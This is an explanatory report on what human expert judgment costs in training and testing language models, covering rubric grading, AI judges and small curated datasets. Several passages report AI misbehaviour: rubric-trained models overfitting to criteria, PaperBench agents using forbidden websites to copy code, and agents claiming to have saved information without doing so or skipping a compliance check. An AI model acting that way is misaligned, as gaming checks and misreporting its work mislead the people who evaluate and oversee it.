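|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 0.71 |
| ResearchRubrics | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 |
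| PaperBench | o3-mini | 0.83 |

The HealthBench figure comes from Sharma and colleagues. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but PaperBench's narrow criteria may be one reason for its higher score. All five judges do much better than chance but make many mistakes on individual criteria.

The wording of a rubric affects how reliably a judge applies it. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by one to three points. When a language model rewrote the criteria with extra qualifications and examples, agreement fell by about 20 points. Allowing "partially satisfied" as a verdict also lowered agreement, to between 0.53 and 0.57, though agreement is harder to reach with three options than with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that automated expansion can't replace expert curation, but many of them work for Scale AI, which sells expert-made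 data, and they tested only one way of rewriting the criteria.

### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal and colleagues, also at Scale AI, used rubric scores as a training reward. They had AI models write about 20,000 rubrics each for medicine and science, with 7.5 criteria per rubric on average. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini then scored the answers, and training reinforced those that scored above average, as in DeepSeek's method. This worked better overall when GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10 than when it checked each criterion separately.

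On HealthBench, the model trained this way did up to 31% better, in relative terms, than one trained with a judge that scored answers without a rubric. In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, which already had physicians' rubrics, and tested on another 1,000:

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
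| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer, without any rubric, produced about two-thirds of the largest improvement. Physicians' rubrics worked no better than those a model had derived from a reference answer. An expert might therefore only need to write one good answer and let a model turn it into criteria. That could save a lot of money in training. At ResearchRubrics' 28 hours each, 20,000 rubrics would take 560,000 hours and cost about $104 million at the $185 an hour that Mercor's clients pay, though rubrics for short medical questions should take far less time.

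GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge. The model trained on science rubrics improved by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that need almost no judging. This gain is better evidence of real learning, but it is much smaller.

Research in 2026 has combined rubrics with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study that used automatic checks for problems with a known answer and rubrics for open-ended ones, which worked better than using either alone. Another study used rubrics to penalise spurious reasoning in maths, even when the final answer was correct. Rewards based only on the final answer reinforce every step that leads to a correct one, including spurious ones.

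Researchers can also take criteria from work that experts have already published. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, which has 21,400 questions from 75 fields. Its criteria come partly from survey articles and partly from a model's own knowledge, so experts didn't have to write them.

### Experts at the start of the test

Besides the contractors who write rubrics and those who grade answers against them, 凤凰网 found some whose job is to grade the rubrics.

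The work can start well before anyone writes a criterion. In one kind of project, a team of professionals role-plays a company and produces a hundred or more documents, for example about a mining firm considering data centres. One worker recalled spending 16 hours a day on this for several days. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that the model fails, along with rubrics for grading them. Both teams' hours count towards F.

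*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) uses experts' instructions both to guide the agent and to grade its work. Four front-end engineers wrote instructions for turning a design file into a website. They included steps that anyone can verify in the record of a run, such as saving the design's colours and styles in a file before building the page's components. AI judges then grade the run against criteria based on these steps.

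On the same 92 runs, three AI judges agreed more often with the engineers' criteria than with AI-written ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.60 with the engineers' criteria and 0.46 with the AI's. However, the engineers had written four sets of criteria and the AI eight, so the smaller number may explain some of the difference. Chandwani works for Metaphi, a company that contributed to the test.

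*Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) similarly proposes that experts prepare difficult situations, scoring guidelines and rules for checking the record, which software then applies in every later test. The study used such material in 470 runs of 50 agent turns each. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose testing software the study uses, so the study's favourable conclusions need independent confirmation.

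The most convincing results are failures that a program can confirm. Some agents claimed to have saved information without using the tool that saves it, and others skipped a required compliance check. Once an expert writes the rule, software can check for the missing step in any number of runs. Bousetouane separates these findings from the AI judges' scores, which depend more on the judge.

### What the criteria miss

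LH-Bench also compared AI judges with a human expert, who rated the finished websites without seeing the judges' scores. On individual runs, agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.06 for how the agent had worked and 0.08 for the finished site. The low agreement on how the agent had worked is not surprising, because the expert saw only the finished site. The low agreement on the site itself is more worrying, since the judges and the expert were assessing the same thing. But there was only one expert, and another might have agreed more with the judges.

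Over many runs, the expert and the judges did agree on which of the three main agents was worst. A rubric can therefore be reliable enough to rank systems but not to grade single outputs. Training depends on grading single outputs reliably, because the algorithm rewards individual answers to the same prompt.

The second part of LH-Bench covers AI-made teaching material such as videos. Specialists preferred Gemini's version in 34% of comparisons, but the AI judge picked it in about 48%, even though specialists had written the judge's criteria. Gupta and Chandwani suspect that the judge gave too much weight to polished production and too little to accuracy. It's unclear how much of the gap comes from missing criteria and how much from poor judging.

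A cheaper rubric can also leave out important checks. A version of PaperBench that checks only the code, without running it, cuts the cost of grading from $66 to about $10. But o1's scores on this version and the full one had a correlation of only 0.48. Code that looks right to a judge often doesn't reproduce the paper's results.

### Learning to satisfy the list

PaperBench's agents never see the rubrics. A model trained with rubrics may not see them either, but it still learns what they reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, compare this to overfitting, because the model fits one particular list of criteria rather than the broader standard behind it. They consider the problem underexplored, and most of the evidence is indirect.

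Rubrics that add up points tend to reward longer answers. Answer B in the bicarbonate example would score 100% if it also included the calculation, no matter how many irrelevant paragraphs it contained. In ResearchRubrics, longer reports by Gemini and OpenAI's system tended to score higher, but the correlations were only about 0.24 to 0.28, so length accounts for 6% to 8% of the variation in scores. Sharma and colleagues attribute much of that to longer reports containing more useful information. As far as is known, these systems weren't trained on the test's rubrics, so the effect could be stronger in a model that was.

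Negative criteria are meant to discourage padding and other tricks, but AI-written ones may not be good enough. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, with and without them. They suggest that writing a useful negative criterion requires an expert to predict how the model will fail.

Some cheating also leaves no sign in the finished work. In ten of the 646 PaperBench runs, agents used forbidden websites, which could include the original authors' code. OpenAI found these runs by searching the agents' logs for banned addresses and checking the matches by hand. A grader applying a rubric to the submission alone would probably have given the copied work full credit.

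### Rewriting rubrics as models improve

According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year. Criteria that nearly every answer meets no longer help distinguish or train models. But they can still reveal unreliable behaviour. When a model answered the same HealthBench question 16 times, its worst answer scored about a third lower than its average.

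凤凰网 reports that some developers now want rubrics only for tasks that their models can't yet do. A contractor must find such a task before writing any criteria, and this gets harder with each new model. Katya, the Mercor worker whose first project stopped after two days, later got a nearly identical one in which she also had to find tasks the model failed. She had no extra time for this and earned $8 less an hour.

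Rubrics can also change during training. A model reviews recent answers and failures, updates the criteria, and learns from the new version. Shan and Shao warn that this can create a feedback loop in which the criteria drift from their original purpose. People would have to check regularly for this drift, so F would no longer be a one-time cost.

Developers may also lose quality if they try to keep F low. One retail specialist told 凤凰网 that her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to write a question they couldn't answer.

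## Training on small, carefully chosen datasets

A developer could also pay the high price of expert work but buy very little of it. Several experiments since 2023 suggest that a language model can learn a new way of answering from about a thousand good examples. If that is also true of professional work, a developer can afford to pay an expert for a full day on each example, and the rising cost per judgment matters much less.

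### The price of a thousand examples

If experts spend eight hours writing or checking each example, a thousand examples take 8,000 hours, a year's work for four people. Paying the experts $150 an hour would cost $1.2 million. Buying the examples through a company like Mercor, whose clients pay up to about twice what contractors receive, could raise the price to $2.4 million.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs in 2024. The $1.2 million dataset would have added 0.25% to that, so a leading developer could easily afford it if a thousand examples are enough. At the same price per example, 50,000 would cost $60 million. Even the smaller dataset would be a large expense for a developer with a small budget, since it would cost four times what DeepSeek spent on computing for R1's reasoning training.

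### LIMA

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, trained a version of Meta's LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers. The model learned only by imitating the answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. There was no reward model and no reinforcement learning. The examples came from several places:

- 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, half of them on science and technology
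- 200 how-to articles from wikiHow
- 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit
- 50 language tasks from an existing collection
- 200 prompts that the researchers made up and answered themselves

The researchers took the top answers to highly rated Stack Exchange questions, keeping only those that users had scored at least 10. Software removed answers that were very short, very long or written in the first person. The researchers also wrote their own answers in a uniform tone, which they found laborious. They wanted the prompts to be as varied as possible and the answers to be as similar in style as possible.

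Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain why so few examples might work. Under this hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer, or saw no significant difference, in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, a model trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA did better than the fifth model, which was the same size but trained on 52,000 examples.

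These percentages include ties, so the workers still preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of cases. The researchers also got most of the judgment behind the training data for free, because forum users and wikiHow's moderators had already picked out good answers. Developers won't find a thousand excellent legal briefs or audit reports sorted by votes on a public website.

The dataset also had gaps. Only 13 examples showed how to refuse a harmful request, and LIMA responded safely to just six of ten malicious test prompts. The dataset had no longer conversations, and adding 30 of them greatly improved how LIMA handled them. Filling gaps like these may cost little, but someone has to identify them first.

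### What later research made of the hypothesis

Some later work supports the hypothesis. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's stylistic words, and that forcing new facts into the model at this stage makes it invent more false ones.

Critics have shown that on many tasks, a model needs a lot of fine-tuning before its performance stops improving. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the dispute has persisted partly because nobody had defined the hypothesis clearly. Some supporters point to how few examples a model needs, others to how few of its parameters have to change, and others to how much a good prompt can do without any training. Of these, only the number of examples directly affects the cost of human judgment.

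### Reasoning from a thousand examples

In early 2025, two teams tried the same approach on competition maths, which depends much less on style. Both trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and a solution for each. Software removed faulty entries and then every question that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the remaining 24,496, the software picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those for which Gemini had reasoned at length.

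In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used AI models to filter tens of millions of problems down to 817 hard ones. They gathered solutions from official answer keys, human experts and several AI models. They studied which solutions were clearest and included the most checks of their own steps, then used fixed rules and a language model to select the best.

| Team | Training data | Examples | Score on the 2024 AIME |
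|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | None | 0 | 26.7% |
| s1 | Random choice from the pool | 1,000 | 36.7% |
| s1 | Chosen set | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| s1 | Whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3% |
| LIMO | None | 0 | 16.5% |
| LIMO | Random choice from NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| LIMO | OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% |
| LIMO | Chosen set | 817 | 57.1% |

The competition has 30 problems, so the scores from training on s1's chosen set and on the whole pool differ by just one problem. The two teams also report different starting scores for the same model. Still, the gains are far too large to be noise, and in both studies the choice of examples mattered more than their number. The s1 model reached 56.7% when software made it reason longer by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop.

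More data can still help. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size on about 800,000 examples, and it scored 72.6%. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether training on 1,000 examples could match that score.

LIMO's results also depended heavily on pre-training. When Ye and colleagues used the same 817 examples to train an older Qwen model of the same size, it scored only 10.0%. The newer model had been pre-trained on more and better maths and code. A developer therefore can't expect a thousand examples to be enough in a field that pre-training barely covered.

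### Who paid for the judgment

The reasoning in s1's examples came from Gemini, a stronger model that scored 60.0% on the same competition, slightly more than s1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version called s1.1 replaced Gemini's reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's. Ye and colleagues also used R1, and in one experiment described its solutions as the best available. Anyone who copies R1's reasoning benefits from DeepSeek's millions of automatically checked answers without paying for them.

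This is a cheap way to catch up with a stronger model, but the developer of the strongest model has no better one to copy. It would have to buy the examples from people or produce them with the more expensive methods that DeepSeek used.

The examples didn't all have to be correct. An AI grader accepted only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's final set, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted the model to learn how to reason. Because s1 used no expert judgments, it is weak evidence about what a thousand careful ones would achieve.

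The order of work also affects the cost. Gemini had to solve all 59,029 questions before the software could pick 1,000, because the selection depended partly on the length of each solution. If experts had written the solutions at $1,200 each, they would have cost about $71 million. The smaller set reduced training time from 394 GPU hours to seven, but at $2.50 an hour that saves less than $1,000. To save expert time, a developer has to choose the questions before the experts answer them, as LIMO mostly did.

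### One problem and two million attempts

Reinforcement learning can work with even fewer tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem about the wind pressure on a sail. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems instead brought it to 75.2%.

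The researchers found the problem by first training the model on all 1,209 problems and looking for the one on which its accuracy varied most. This step may not have been necessary, since training on most of the other problems they tried one at a time raised the score by about 30 points or more. The exceptions included one problem that was too hard and one with a wrong answer key.

Training on one problem still required 1.9 million judgments, because the model attempted it 1,024 times in each of the 1,860 training steps that led to its best score, and a program checked every answer. At Lee and colleagues' price of $0.67 per human judgment, checking the answers by hand would have cost about $1.3 million. The experiment shows that a developer may need very few tasks when checking is automatic, but not that a few human judgments are enough.

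Much of the improvement also had little to do with solving the problem. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and only encouraged the model to vary its output, the score still rose to 63.4%, a gain of 27 of the 38 points. They suspect the model mainly learned to format its answers as expected. Training on one problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score by five points from 40.8%, while training on the full set raised it by only about two. These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis fairly well, but they suggest that the method mostly brings out abilities that certain models already have.

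### Labels for the hardest cases

Google reported in August 2025 that it had replaced a large set of cheap labels with a small set of expert ones. According to a summary of the work, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025), experts labelled cases close to the boundary between categories, where the model struggled, over five or six rounds. They provided about 250 to 450 labels in total, compared with about 100,000 from crowd workers. A label on a borderline case carries more information than one on a clear case, just as a comparison does when the reward model can't predict the answer.

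Google measured how well the trained model's decisions matched those of experts. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, this agreement was 55% to 65% higher when it was trained on the expert labels than when it was trained on the crowd labels. Because this gain is relative, we can't tell from it how close the model came to matching the experts.

The experiment changed both the choice of cases and the people who labelled them. A model trained on experts' labels has an advantage when the test measures agreement with experts. Some of the gain might therefore have remained if the experts had labelled randomly chosen cases.

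This experiment reduced the number of labels about 220-fold to 400-fold. Google claims reductions of up to 10,000-fold in its production systems, with equal or better quality. Even with a 220-fold reduction, each expert label could cost 220 times as much as a crowd label before the total bill rose. But a classifier only has to put each case in the right category, which is much simpler than writing a report or completing a long task.

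### One expert call per round

Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SYNACT*, applied a similar idea to AI agents. A run of 17 steps may contain only one or two decisions that determine how it ends, so having an expert read the whole record wastes most of the expert's time. Their method, SynAct, looks for those decisions first:

1. The agent attempts each training task eight times.
2. Software finds points where different attempts faced the same situation but took different actions.
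3. It scores each point by how closely the action is linked to the final outcome.
4. An expert receives the highest-scoring points from all the tasks together and writes a rule of two to four lines, along with a description of the mistake it should prevent.
5. When the agent later fails a task, an AI check looks for that mistake. If it finds the mistake, the agent tries again with the rule in its instructions.

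The score is the mutual information between the action A and the outcome O:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome in bits, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose the agent chooses one action in four of eight attempts, which all end the same way, and a different action in the other four, which all end another way. The action fully determines the outcome, so the score is 1 bit. If all eight attempts end the same way, the score is 0, no matter how much the actions differ. The outcomes don't have to include a success, so the software can also find useful decisions in tasks that the agent always fails.

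Liu and colleagues tested four agent models on four kinds of task, including database queries and customer service. After one call to the expert, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 percentage points. With up to ten calls, the average gain was 11.7 points, but this figure is somewhat too optimistic because it uses the best round for each combination of model and task, chosen by its score on the test itself. Two earlier methods needed 50 and 100 expert calls per training run.

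The expert in these experiments was an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that a person could do the same job, with the reading taking minutes rather than hours. In their worked example, the material was about 27,000 characters long, or roughly 18 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. But nobody has tested whether a human expert would write equally good rules from it, or how long writing them would take. The expert's quality does seem to matter, since replacing Opus with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut the gain from 8.8 points to 4.9 on the tasks where the rule applied.

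It is also unclear how much choosing decisions carefully contributed. It worked better than choosing them at random in an early comparison, but the two methods did about equally well after one round under the final test conditions. Much of the benefit came from applying the rule only after the first attempt failed. This requires a way to detect failure, and a program could do that in all four tests. SynAct also never changed the agents' weights, so it is evidence about writing better instructions with little expert time, not about training a model on few judgments.

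### The judgments that remain

Meta's own work shows that a small number of written examples doesn't remove the need for human comparisons. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained its next chatbot two months after LIMA appeared. Meta stopped collecting written answers at 27,540 because the quality was already good enough, which partly agrees with LIMA. But it then collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train reward models.

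Meta gathered these comparisons in weekly batches because the reward model needed fresh judgments as the chatbot changed. Christiano and colleagues had found the same need with Pong. SynAct's expert also has to look at new runs after each rule, because fixing the most common mistake reveals others. A good written answer lasts longer because it remains correct however the model changes, but it becomes less useful once the model can produce a better one.

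Such a collection would cost far more for professional work. If an example takes eight hours to produce and judging takes 27% as long, as in GDPval, a comparison takes 2.2 hours and costs about $324. At that price, 1.4 million comparisons would cost around $450 million, nearly as much as OpenAI's final training runs in 2024. Newer methods may need far fewer comparisons, but LIMA doesn't show that, because it used none in training.

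New fields add to the cost of the examples too, though some skills carry over. LIMO's maths examples raised the model's score on a set of difficult science questions from 48.0% to 66.7%. This carryover is less likely to help with a company's internal procedures or with specialist work that rarely appears in public text. A set of 1,000 examples for each of GDPval's 44 occupations would cost $53 million, or 11% of OpenAI's spending on final runs.

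Testing requires new judgments for every model. Zhou and colleagues needed 1,500 comparisons to test LIMA against five other models, more than the 1,000 examples they trained it on. Confirming a 56% win rate takes 731 comparisons, which would cost $237,000 at $324 each. Five such tests would cost as much as the thousand training examples.

Small datasets therefore mainly reduce the one-time cost of showing a model how to do work it can already partly do. They don't reduce the recurring cost of checking its later work. One round of those tests for all 44 occupations would cost about $10 million, and the developer would have to pay again for each new version it wanted to compare.
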